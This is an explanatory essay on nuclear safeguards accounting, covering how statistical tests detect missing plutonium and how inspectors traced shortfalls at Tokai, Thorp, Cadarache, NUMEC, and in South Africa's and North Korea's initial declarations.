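| Part of the plant | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping and dissolving fuel | 64% | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| Chemical separation | 97% | 82% | 25% | 20% |
| Plutonium store, at its full 9.9 tonnes | 26% | 24% | 17% | 13% |

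In the separation area, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium falls from 97 per cent if it is removed over a week to 20 per cent if it is removed over a year. By the reasoning behind the 3.29 rule, these results imply a sigma MUF of about 2.3 kg over a week and 10 kg over a year. The yearly figure is well under 0.1 per cent of the plutonium that the plant would handle, so the study assumed far better measurements than Miller did, yet it still found no way to detect slow losses reliably.

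In the store, by contrast, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the large stock, which operators have to measure at every balance, however short the period. Hakkila and colleagues calculated that if the store held only 1 tonne, the chance of detecting a loss over seven days would rise from 26 to 99 per cent. They recommended limiting the plutonium in storage, which would make the accounts more sensitive without better instruments.

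Frequent balances also allow sequential tests, which use the whole series of results as it comes in. The statistician E. S. Page devised a widely used one in 1954. After each balance, staff add the new MUF to a running total and subtract a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. A total above a chosen limit counts as an alarm.

Suppose a plant closes a balance every week, with a sigma MUF of 2 kg, an allowance of 1 kg and a limit of 8 kg. If someone takes 10 kg in one week, the total jumps by about 9 kg and the alarm will usually sound at once. If someone takes 2 kg every week, the total rises by an average of 1 kg a week, so the alarm sounds after about eight weeks, when about 16 kg is gone.

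If someone takes 8 kg over a year, or about 0.15 kg a week, the weekly allowance is larger than the theft, so the total keeps falling back to zero. By a standard approximation, an honest plant would set off this alarm about once every six and a half years. The thief would set it off about once every four years, when about 32 kg would be missing. A smaller allowance would make the test more sensitive to slow theft, but random errors would then push the total up more often, and the plant would have to raise the limit to avoid more false alarms.

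The example assumes that each week's errors are independent, but an overstated closing stock makes MUF too low in one week and too high in the next. Statisticians can correct for this. A lasting calibration error is harder to deal with because it looks like slow theft.

Rokkasho's design includes continuous monitoring of the solutions in its tanks and an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese authorities. The plant began trials with spent fuel in 2006 but had not begun commercial operation by August 2024, when its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, again postponed completion, this time to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. Miller's estimate is for a plant at full capacity, which Rokkasho had not reached.

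### What an alarm is worth

Even at a plant that meets the 1977 probabilities, most alarms will be false. In the earlier example of 1,000 balances with one diversion, about one alarm in eleven was real at a false alarm probability of 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the 999 balances without a diversion produce about 50 alarms and the one with a diversion produces about one, so about 2 per cent of alarms are real.

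The results are worse when the theft is small compared with the measurement error. The next table shows them for the example plant, which has a sigma MUF of 5.93 kg, if one balance in 1,000 conceals a loss of 8 kg.

| False alarm probability | Alarm level | Chance of detecting 8 kg | False alarms per 1,000 balances | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.8 kg | 16% | 10 | 1.6% |
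| 5% | 9.8 kg | 38% | 50 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 7.6 kg | 53% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5.0 kg | 69% | 200 | 0.3% |

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms. He points out that people have put up with more sensitive airport screening since the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they think preventing a catastrophe is worth an occasional false alarm. He thinks the IAEA's 1970s probabilities are too lax for a world in which terrorists might want plutonium. He also blames disputes that dragged on for years, such as those at Tokai in Japan, on the agency's reluctance to treat unexplained gaps as violations.

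The airport comparison is imperfect. A guard can clear a false alarm by opening a bag, but a plutonium plant may have to stop production and clean out equipment. Suspicion also falls on a government, which may resent it. Under the American rules, however, a plant can close an alarm by finding the clerical error that caused it, identifying some other cause, or showing that no material is missing. It must telephone the commission if it has not resolved an alarm within the agreed time. If the test indicates a sudden loss of more than five formula kilograms, the plant must generally suspend the work concerned. An international inspectorate could handle its alarms in the same routine way, which would make a higher alarm rate easier to tolerate.

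The greater weakness of Lyman's proposal is that it would help least at the plants that worry him most. At the example plant, raising the false alarm probability from 5 to 20 per cent would nearly double the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. At Rokkasho, on Miller's figures, the error is nine times larger than such a loss. The same change there would raise the chance of detection from 6 to 23 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent chance of a false alarm.

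Inspectors also have evidence that does not depend on measuring plutonium. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras and radiation detectors can monitor the openings through which material could leave. A reply to Lyman is that inspectors should rely partly on these measures, and Hakkila and colleagues tried to work out how much. They modelled detectors at the openings of the area that receives, chops and dissolves fuel, and found a better than 95 per cent chance of at least one alarm during the removal of 8 kg, even if the removal took a year. For accounting in the chopping and dissolving part, the chance over the same period was only 9 per cent.

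At the plutonium store, the surveillance detectors had a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg over ten days, but only a 19 per cent chance if the removal took a year. Accounting and surveillance together would detect the year-long removal about 30 per cent of the time, assuming they were independent and nobody had tampered with either. The detectors would also add about seven false alarms a year in the fuel area and four in the store.

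These results came from models of generic sensors, and Hakkila and colleagues warned that real devices would have to perform as well as the modelled ones for these results to hold. They also found no accepted way to calculate how well surveillance protects the measurements from falsification. Cameras and seals therefore work well against sudden theft, and against slow theft where detectors can cover every exit. Slow theft from a large plutonium store remains hard to detect by either method.

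## How inspectors trace a shortfall at a nuclear plant

When a shortfall is too large to put down to measurement error, plant staff do most of the searching for the material, because they keep the records and control the equipment. Inspectors check the results and ask for more when they are not satisfied. Both tend to begin with cheap checks, such as going back through the ledger, which may take a few days. They stop the plant only as a last resort, because a shutdown is expensive. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the British reprocessing plant Thorp lost £1 million in revenue a day when a leak closed it in 2005.

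Starting with the easiest checks is sensible, but it gives an operator a reason to settle for an easy explanation. Thorp's staff attributed the shortfall to errors in their calculations for a month while dissolved nuclear fuel lay on the floor.

### The order of inquiry

Staff first compare each ledger entry with the original weighing slip or laboratory report, looking for deliveries entered twice, missing decay corrections and figures in the wrong units. If a clerk swaps two neighbouring digits and enters 74.2 kg instead of 72.4 kg, the error is 1.8 kg, and the digits of such an error always add up to nine. A ledger that differs from its source documents by 1.8 kg or 0.27 kg is therefore worth checking for swapped digits.

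Staff then remeasure the material they can reach. They reweigh cans, take fresh samples from tanks and test their instruments against standards of known content. Inspectors repeat some of this with their own equipment, in case the operator has falsified its figures.

If the gap remains, the missing material may be in places where nobody normally measures it well, such as waste drums and the insides of pipes and gloveboxes (sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves). Neutron counters give only a rough estimate from the outside. For a more accurate figure, workers have to open the equipment, brush or wash out the material and send samples to a laboratory.

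Investigators can check seals and camera recordings at any stage. If the seal on a can has stayed intact since the last measurement, they can usually leave the can shut and search elsewhere. Seals and cameras work better in storage areas than in process areas. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

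Throughout, investigators need to test explanations against each other. Each possible cause should leave traces apart from the gap itself.

| Possible cause | What else should be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical mistake | The gap appears in a single report and matches an entry | Compare the books with the original slips |
| Faulty calibration | The gap grows with the amount measured and changes when staff recalibrate | Measure a certified standard |
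| Hold-up | Neutron counts from the equipment rise as the gap grows | Clean out the equipment |
| Leak | Liquid levels, temperatures or samples change outside the pipes | Sample the sump and send in a camera |
| Decay | Americium is present in the right proportion | Analyse the isotopes |
| Theft or diversion | The material is nowhere on the site | Examine seals, exit detectors and shipping records |

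Theft is the hardest of these explanations to establish from the accounts, because the evidence for it is mostly that inspectors have found no other explanation. Finding the missing material can rule theft out, but if inspectors don't find it, theft remains possible, as does any loss that nobody measured at the time.

### Plutonium powder at the Tokai fuel plant

Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, at Tokai, made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxide powders. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator, the state-owned company PNC, noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium.

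PNC already suspected hold-up and had worked with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to build a neutron counter that could measure the powder in place. According to Lyman, its uncertainty was about 15 per cent. Even if the counter had measured exactly 69 kg in the gloveboxes, that uncertainty would have been too large to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. If the 15 per cent was one standard deviation, the error was 10.4 kg, and inspectors could have said with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than 17 kg was missing. If it was two standard deviations, the limit was still 8.5 kg, just over a significant quantity.

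The limit would have been below 8 kg only if the standard deviation had been about 7 per cent or less. An instrument that met today's IAEA targets might just have achieved this. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported that the plant had 17 gloveboxes for plutonium powder. If the powder were spread evenly among them, random errors would largely cancel, and the combined error would be about 5.6 per cent. The limit would then be 6.3 kg, before allowing for any error in the 69 kg.

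The IAEA asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and measure it by chemical analysis, but PNC resisted. The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in May 1994. *Japan's missing plutonium* (The Independent, 1994) reported that the group had asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. PNC then agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder and install better equipment. The work cost about $100 million, including the new gloveboxes. In November 1996 PNC announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

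Hold-up convincingly explains most of the shortfall, because the clean-out reduced it by roughly 60 kg. Kuperman and colleagues note that the remainder was still at least a significant quantity. By then, more than two years had passed since the disclosure and about eight since the operators first noticed the powder, compared with a detection goal of one month.

Jinzaburo Takagi, a nuclear physicist who led a Japanese anti-nuclear group, asked why Japan could get away with a discrepancy larger than the amounts for which people attacked North Korea. His question was fair while PNC was refusing to open the gloveboxes. Once PNC opened them, inspectors had physical evidence that no government assurance could replace.

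The same site held between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in scrap from decades of fuel-making, according to press reports from the 1990s that Lyman cites. Much of the scrap was impure, and its moisture and light elements produced extra neutrons. These raised the error of a counter designed for clean scrap to between 10 and 50 per cent, compared with an international standard of 4 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, the standard deviation for 150 kg would be 15 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 49 kg. Remeasuring the scrap could not help until somebody changed the material. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme in which PNC would make the scrap uniform enough for laboratory samples to represent it.

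### Spent fuel at the Tokai reprocessing plant

A separate plant at Tokai, which opened in 1977, extracted plutonium from spent fuel. By 2003 it had processed about 1,003 tonnes of fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). In January 2003 the government disclosed that the plant had received 206 kg less plutonium than the power stations' figures implied, a shortfall of nearly 3 per cent.

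The gap was a shipper-receiver difference, and the shippers had never measured their plutonium. A government paper to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission explains that power companies used computer models of the reactor to calculate how much plutonium their fuel contained. The first measurement came after the plant had dissolved the fuel and collected the solution in an input tank. If the models overestimated how much plutonium the reactors produced, some of the 206 kg might never have existed.

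The government, the IAEA and the operator set up a joint working group, which found three other causes. Some plutonium had stuck to the fuel's metal cladding, and the plant had underestimated the amount when it discarded the cladding. Some had decayed while the fuel was in storage. Some had left in undissolved sludge. When staff rinsed the filters that cleaned the solution, the rinse carried this sludge to the tanks for highly radioactive waste, bypassing the input tank where plutonium accounting began.

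In April 2003 the government published a corrected account.

| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Original difference | 206 kg |
| Discarded with liquid waste | −106 kg |
| Decayed into americium | −29 kg |
| Stuck to cladding | −12 kg |
| Corrected difference | 59 kg |

The science ministry called the earlier figure a computational error and said there was no fear that anyone had taken plutonium out of the plant. "Computational error" was too mild a description, because the corrections concerned real plutonium that had not been tracked in the accounts, most of it in waste that nobody had measured properly for years.

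Lyman objects that it was unclear how Japan could have derived such precise figures, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in cladding and liquid waste and to know the fuel's original isotopic composition. The objection is strongest for the waste. A 10 per cent error in the 106 kg estimate would exceed 10 kg, so the corrected difference could easily be wrong by more than a significant quantity. According to the newspaper Dawn, an official had put the plutonium in the waste at 94 kg in January, so the estimate had risen by 12 kg by April.

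The other two corrections are easier to defend. Operators measured the plutonium on the cladding using a neutron monitor they had developed with Los Alamos. The decay figure is at least plausible. If a tenth of the roughly 7.1 tonnes of plutonium was the short-lived isotope plutonium-241, an average wait of about ten months between the power station and the input tank would account for 29 kg.

The IAEA also had some evidence of its own, having agreed with Japan in 1996 on random sampling of the liquid waste. In January 2003 it expected the corrected amounts to agree with its independent data, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. Independent samples answer Lyman better than the operator's calculations do, but sludge settles, so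 a sample from a tank may not represent everything in it.

About 59 kg, or 0.8 per cent of the plutonium, remained unexplained. Errors in the reactor models are the obvious candidate, since they were the only cause on the working group's list that had not been deducted in the April figures. Nobody could test this by measuring the fuel, because the plant had already dissolved it.

### The leak at Thorp

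Thorp, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield in north-west England, also compared the calculated amount of plutonium with the measured amount. According to Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006) in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, staff calculated a book value from each fuel assembly's history in the reactor. They then dissolved the fuel in nitric acid and sent the solution, known as liquor, to one of two accountancy tanks. The tanks hung from the roof of a shielded cell, where staff could weigh the whole tank and sample its contents.

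A feed pipe cracked just above one of these tanks. The liquor escaped before it was measured, so its loss could not upset the accounts for later stages of the plant. Like the sludge at Tokai, it never entered those accounts, and only a comparison with the reactor records could reveal the loss.

Investigators from the UK's nuclear safety regulator concluded that about 83 cubic metres of liquor had leaked onto the cell floor, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* summarises. They dated the start of the leak to before 28 August 2004 and its discovery by staff to 20 April 2005. The liquor contained some 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give 190 kg of plutonium, which may be a rule-of-thumb figure because it is exactly 1 per cent of the 19 tonnes of uranium in the operator's early estimate.

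The operator's board of inquiry and the regulator reconstructed what staff could have known at each stage. The plant's shipper-receiver difference normally stayed within 0.45 per cent either way.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2004 | A sample from the sump under the tanks contains 50 g of uranium per litre | The laboratory faxes the result because a computer link is down; managers see it only after the leak comes to light |
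| 26 November 2004 | A neighbouring sump contains 9 g per litre | None |
| 15 January 2005 | The liquid level in the sump jumps 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C | None |
| 24 February 2005 | The neighbouring sump contains 60 g per litre | None |
| 17 March 2005 | The difference for fuel processed from September to January is 3 per cent | An independent check confirms the figure, but staff suspect a calculation error |
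| 22 March 2005 | A recheck of the previous summer's fuel also gives an abnormal result | Safeguards staff speed up the remaining calculations |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences for two other batches of work are 3.9 and 9 per cent | Staff trace the old sump samples and ask for a camera inspection |
| 19–20 April 2005 | A camera shows liquor on the cell floor | The plant shuts down |

The sump should have held only a little dilute acid. A reading of 50 g of uranium per litre was about a fifth of the concentration in the tanks, and the board considered that only a significant leak could have produced it. One such sample, correctly interpreted, could have ended the search in August 2004. The level alarm was no help because the gauge had stuck. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the gauge had been in low-level alarm for 85 per cent of the time since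 2000 and that supervisors had stopped paying attention.

Everyone the board interviewed had believed that losses on this scale could only be paperwork errors. An abnormal difference is more often a mistake than a leak, so the safeguards staff were right to recheck the calculations. But once an independent calculation had confirmed the 3 per cent difference on 17 March, a leak was an obvious alternative explanation, and they should have tested it by checking the sump samples, which would have taken an afternoon. The camera inspection took place more than a month later, partly because operations managers, who did not know its purpose, postponed it over a weekend.

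The accounts eventually revealed the leak, but how well they worked is disputed. Lyman considers them a failure. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had called Thorp's near-real-time accountancy fully operational, yet neither raised an alarm about the leak for eight months. In February 2005, when liquor had already leaked onto the cell floor, the operator defended a published shortfall of 29.6 kg of plutonium at Sellafield by describing the statistical systems at Thorp as "the most advanced in the world". Livens and Bodel reply that the accounts were meant to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant, and took over a month to complete after each run.

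That defence is weaker because speed matters for non-proliferation. Someone drawing off liquor before it reached the accountancy tanks would have caused the same difference in the accounts, on the same timetable. The situation was saved because the liquor was highly radioactive and had stayed in a sealed, steel-lined cell, where it could be found with a camera.

Efforts to improve the accounts had also helped to cause the leak. From 1996 operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this would improve the measurements. The stirring made the tanks swing, and after about 800,000 cycles the pipe failed.

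Staff had recovered the liquor by June 2005. The operator pleaded guilty to three breaches of its site licence, paid a £500,000 fine and received permission to restart in January 2007. Of all the cases here, this one left the least doubt about where the material had gone.

### More plutonium than expected at Cadarache

A search can also turn up more material than expected. The ATPu, a plant at Cadarache in southern France, made plutonium fuel for about 40 years. Before dismantling it, its owner, the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), estimated that 8 kg of plutonium remained as dust in some 450 gloveboxes. By October 2009 workers had collected about 22 kg, and the CEA expected a total of up to 39 kg, according to *Incident on the ATPu nuclear facility (Cadarache CEA site)* (2009), a notice from the French nuclear safety regulator, ASN.

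The forecast gave a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) of about −31 kg, meaning that Cadarache was expected to hold more material than its books showed. As at the Tokai fuel plant, powder had settled where routine cleaning could not reach. Tokai's count came up short because its books still included the powder, whereas Cadarache had mostly written it off.

Poncelet (2018), in *Le démantèlement de l'ATPu*, an account sympathetic to the industry, explains how the discrepancy arose at the plant. Staff weighed everything that came in and went out, and accountants generally attributed any plutonium that might be hidden within the measurement error to dust in the waste. Much of it was still in the gloveboxes. The fullest glovebox was estimated to hold 1.5 kg but held 10.5 kg, more than the CEA had expected in the whole plant.

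Spread over 40 years, the excess comes to less than 1 kg a year, far too little for an annual balance at a large plant to reveal. Marignac (2009), in *Large discrepancy in amount of plutonium at shutdown French MOX plant*, argues that the accountancy system had failed in its purpose of ensuring that no diversion of a significant quantity went unnoticed. There was no sign of theft, but the argument is sound because the accountants' habit of assigning small losses to waste would also have concealed the removal of 30 kg over the same period.

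In 2002 Euratom reported an unacceptable amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) at Cadarache. By 2004 it had accepted an explanation based on differences between inspectors' and operators' measurements and on poorly defined old material. Some of that shortfall may have been material left in the gloveboxes, but the 2009 find does not establish this.

ASN said the CEA had known about the find since June 2009 but had declared it only on 6 October. The CEA replied that it had told the regulator's inspectors in person on 11 June and that Euratom had known by 23 June, according to World Nuclear News' *Plutonium cleanup suspended after mix-up* (2009). ITER's *CEA* (2009) partly reconciles the two accounts. ITER, the fusion project next door, says the estimate rose from 22 kg in June to nearly 39 kg in September, and that the CEA sent a formal letter only once it trusted the figures. Waiting for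 a firm number before making a declaration can leave the regulator unaware for months.

ASN stopped work on 14 October because it feared that the unexpected plutonium had cut the margin against an accidental chain reaction. On 3 November it let the CEA resume work on 22 of the remaining 220 gloveboxes, and it lifted the last restrictions in 2012. A court fined the CEA €15,000 for failing to report the incident at once. The dismantling ended in 2016.

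The extra plutonium was found during the clean-out, but the clean-out could not be used to verify every past waste entry. To check those entries, investigators would have had to find the drums that had already left the site and measure all the drums, with errors of about 11 per cent.

### A small gap in Iran

The size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to how hard it will be to resolve. In 2011, at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, IAEA inspectors checked natural uranium metal and process waste left over from experiments between 1995 and 2002. Their measurements differed from Iran's declaration by 19.8 kg. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so that amount contains only about 140 g of the isotope, a tiny fraction of what a bomb requires.

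Kuperman and colleagues report that the agency reduced the figure in 2012, after more analysis and after Iran had clarified its records, but had not closed the matter by early 2013. The uranium was of little use, but the important question was whether Iran had done more work on uranium metal than it had declared, and weighing the material again could not answer that. Japan's gaps were thousands of times larger, measured in potential bombs, but caused less suspicion because inspectors there were not also looking for hidden work.

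### Missing uranium at NUMEC

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, processed highly enriched uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania, for American government programmes, including naval reactors. In 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled the country's nuclear material, could not account for roughly 100 kg of the uranium, enough for about four bombs by the IAEA's measure. The company attributed the shortfall to processing losses. Some American intelligence officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. The company's president denied it, federal investigations ended without charges, and people who have studied the case still disagree.

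Process loss is a plausible explanation, since large amounts of material collected unnoticed at Cadarache, even in sealed cabinets. If the uranium never left the site except as waste, a complete clean-out in 1965, with laboratory measurements of the scrap, the filters and the buried waste, should have recovered most of it. Finding close to 100 kg would have cleared the company.

Finding much less uranium would not have proved theft, because uranium lost down a drain or up a chimney years earlier would be missing too. Only measurements made when the waste was discharged could have shown how much was lost this way. Investigators could also have compared NUMEC's losses per tonne with those of similar plants, but a high rate might only mean that the company was careless.

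To establish theft, investigators would have needed evidence from outside the accounts, such as a falsified shipping record, a witness to a removal or a sample of the missing uranium collected in Israel. Uranium from an enrichment plant has a characteristic mixture of isotopes, so they could have compared the sample's mixture with that of the batches delivered to Apollo. A match would have been strong evidence only if no other customer had received uranium of the same composition.

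## Checking a country's first declaration against its past production

At Tokai and Thorp, investigators could start from accounts that inspectors had already checked. When a state has run nuclear plants for years before accepting inspection, there are no such accounts. The state supplies its own figure for the opening inventory, and later balances cannot reveal anything left out of it. To test the figure, inspectors have to estimate how much material the state's plants could have made since the programme began, then compare the result with what the state has declared, used and thrown away.

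### Reconstructing past production

An enrichment plant turns natural uranium into a small amount of product rich in uranium-235 and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. The uranium-235 in the product should equal the uranium-235 in the feed, minus what is in the tails and any losses.

Suppose a plant took in 300 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and its tails contain 0.45 per cent. The feed held 2,133 kg of uranium-235 and the tails hold about 1,346 kg, so the product should contain 787 kg, ignoring losses. If the figure for the tails is wrong by only 5 per cent, the estimate for the product changes by 67 kg, or 2.7 significant quantities. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the tails, which operators have least reason to measure because depleted uranium is almost worthless.

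Inspectors can also estimate a plant's output from how it ran. How much enrichment it could do depended on how many of its stages were working, for how long and how well, so inspectors look at shutdown logs, operating settings and electricity bills. This estimate is independent of the tails, and an operator who wanted to hide production would have to falsify many kinds of record consistently. Inspectors also need to know how efficiently the equipment worked, so they interview the people who ran it.

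For plutonium, inspectors start with the reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium and graphite makes a little under a gram of weapons-grade plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. A 25-megawatt reactor running 290 days a year would make about 6.5 kg a year, and a 10 per cent error in its power history would shift the total by about 0.65 kg a year. Inspectors can check the reactor's logs against its fuel, because the proportion of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

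Separated plutonium also carries a rough date. The chemical process that extracts it from spent fuel removes americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays. Ignoring the much slower decay of the americium, the time since separation in years is

t = 20.7 × ln(1 + R)

where R is the number of americium-241 atoms divided by the number of plutonium-241 atoms. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If the chemists left some americium behind, the plutonium will look older than it is. It will look younger only if somebody purified it again or newer plutonium contaminated the sample.

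### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa agreed to full safeguards in September 1991 and submitted its first inventory at the end of October. Its pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989, with a two-year interruption. A larger, semi-commercial plant made low-enriched uranium for a power station. The IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

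South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records, which the inspection team considered insufficient. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the government then added the accounting records of both plants, electricity data from 1980 onwards, a history of uranium imports and movements, and the plants' yearly figures for material unaccounted for. The safeguards agreement required the government to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

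The yearly figures were of little use. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation had compiled them mainly for financial audits, managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain equipment, and the plant had lacked instruments to measure hold-up, the uranium left inside the equipment. The team instead calculated its own uranium-235 balances, which showed an "apparent discrepancy" at each plant. The team suggested that poor accounting might be the cause, since nobody at the pilot plant had properly checked the measurements of depleted uranium.

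The team could test this explanation because the operating records were detailed. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews published by the American government laboratory PNNL, the inspector responsible for the enrichment work recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations and estimating losses. He did not know how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared until he had finished his own estimate. This was a valuable precaution, because knowing the declared figure could have influenced the many judgements he had to make about efficiency and losses.

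Other inspectors told PNNL that the FBI and agencies in other countries had tested samples of the records and confirmed their dates. Inspectors also measured drums of waste on a hillside to estimate roughly how much uranium they held. A proper random sample was hard to take because there were thousands of drums, as well as cobras and pythons.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. It was reporting the result of a search, which had missed the country's nuclear weapons programme. President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, notes that South Africa's 1991 declaration had not mentioned the programme.

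South Africa's weapons programme had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. Before the safeguards agreement took effect, workers had melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, so the declared inventory already included it. The programme's disclosure therefore did not contradict the team's 1992 conclusion about the material. The team had also visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert and reported no evidence of nuclear tests there. This was accurate, but it did not reveal the site's purpose. South Africa had dug two test shafts there in the 1970s and abandoned them unused.

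The agency's inspectors may have been less surprised than their report suggested. One later said that there was far too much highly enriched uranium to have been meant only for the country's research reactor, and that the agency would have had to raise the question itself.

By September 1993 the team had made four more visits to look into the discrepancies. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how the agency re-examined specific periods of operation and the shutdowns between them, and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process gas. This work substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The agency said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium leaving the plant was consistent with what had gone in, and that the declared highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. This was a stronger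 conclusion than the one in 1992, because the agency had now compared the declaration with an estimate, rather than reporting only that it had found nothing wrong.

The team had given the discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant a lower priority and was only beginning to examine it. The weapons programme had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it received. The IAEA did not publish the size of either plant's discrepancy. Outside analysts estimated that the uranium-235 in the highly enriched product could have been 256 kg (about ten significant quantities) more or less than calculated, at two standard deviations, because the enrichment of the tails was so uncertain.

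### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its first report in May 1992. It said it had separated about 100 g of plutonium, roughly an eightieth of a significant quantity, in a single operation in 1990. The plutonium had come from a few damaged fuel rods removed from a small reactor at Yongbyon. Officials also described a 1975 experiment that had produced a few grams from a research reactor.

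Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the gloveboxes where workers had handled the product. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three conflicts between the laboratory results and the declaration. Americium in the wipes pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The proportion of plutonium-240 in the waste and gloveboxes differed from that in the declared plutonium, although all of it should have come from the same fuel. The fuel also seemed to have spent longer in the reactor than North Korea had said, which implied that it had contained more plutonium.

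The 1991 date indicates a later purification, but workers could have been purifying the same 100 g again. The mismatch in plutonium-240 is better evidence of undeclared plutonium, because purifying plutonium again does not change its isotope proportions. North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought that North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the results from the gloveboxes.

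The inspectors could not tell from any of this how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. It might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from the research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from more of the Yongbyon reactor's rods. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that did not match, according to the agency's text of his briefing (IAEA (1993)). There should have been other waste that matched the plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the waste.

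The missing waste offered a way to check the declaration. Blix said that separating a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is far harder to hide than the plutonium itself, a lump smaller than a fist. Satellite photographs supplied by another state showed two likely waste stores near the reprocessing plant. One had the layout of a nuclear waste site, but someone had covered the ground with earth and planted trees. The other was a building that IAEA officials had visited in September 1992, when they saw only one storey, which contained military equipment. Earlier photographs showed a lower storey, now buried.

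North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. It said that both were military sites with no nuclear purpose, and objected that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency replied that it had no interest in military secrets and could arrange a visit that protected them, but that military ownership did not exempt a site from inspection.

On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the places and information open to routine inspectors. The agency had never used this power to seek access to an undeclared site. The Board of Governors called on North Korea to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council.

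According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Board based its finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal of access. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, but inspectors lost another source of evidence when operators began unloading the reactor in May 1994. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions, which would have shown whether the core was the original one from 1986, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods once they were in the storage pond, but by then nobody could have told which part of the core each rod had come from. In June the agency said it could no longer make the selection.

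Albright used intelligence and inspection results to estimate that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium. He warned that such estimates might be high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who had underestimated the stock. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, showed that it had wanted a bomb, but not how much plutonium it had held in 1992.

### Why the two cases ended differently

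The size of the gap does not explain why the IAEA referred North Korea and not South Africa. The uncertainty in South Africa's account was equivalent to about ten bombs, while the agency could not say whether North Korea's undeclared plutonium was enough for even one.

Cooperation explains more of the difference between South Africa and North Korea. South Africa kept its weapons programme secret for 18 months after signing the agreement, and it withheld shipping documents to protect the suppliers of some of its imported uranium. But it let inspectors go wherever they asked and gave them the records and people they needed to test its explanations. North Korea provided few operating records and closed off the two sites where waste could have supported or disproved its account.

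South Africa also had an obvious innocent explanation, since its plant had clearly measured its tails badly. North Korea's samples contradicted its specific statements about how many times it had separated plutonium and from which fuel, and poor bookkeeping does not change the isotopes in a sample. Access to the North Korean sites would have settled the question, but if inspectors had found waste from several kilograms of plutonium, the Board would probably still have reported the case to the Security Council.

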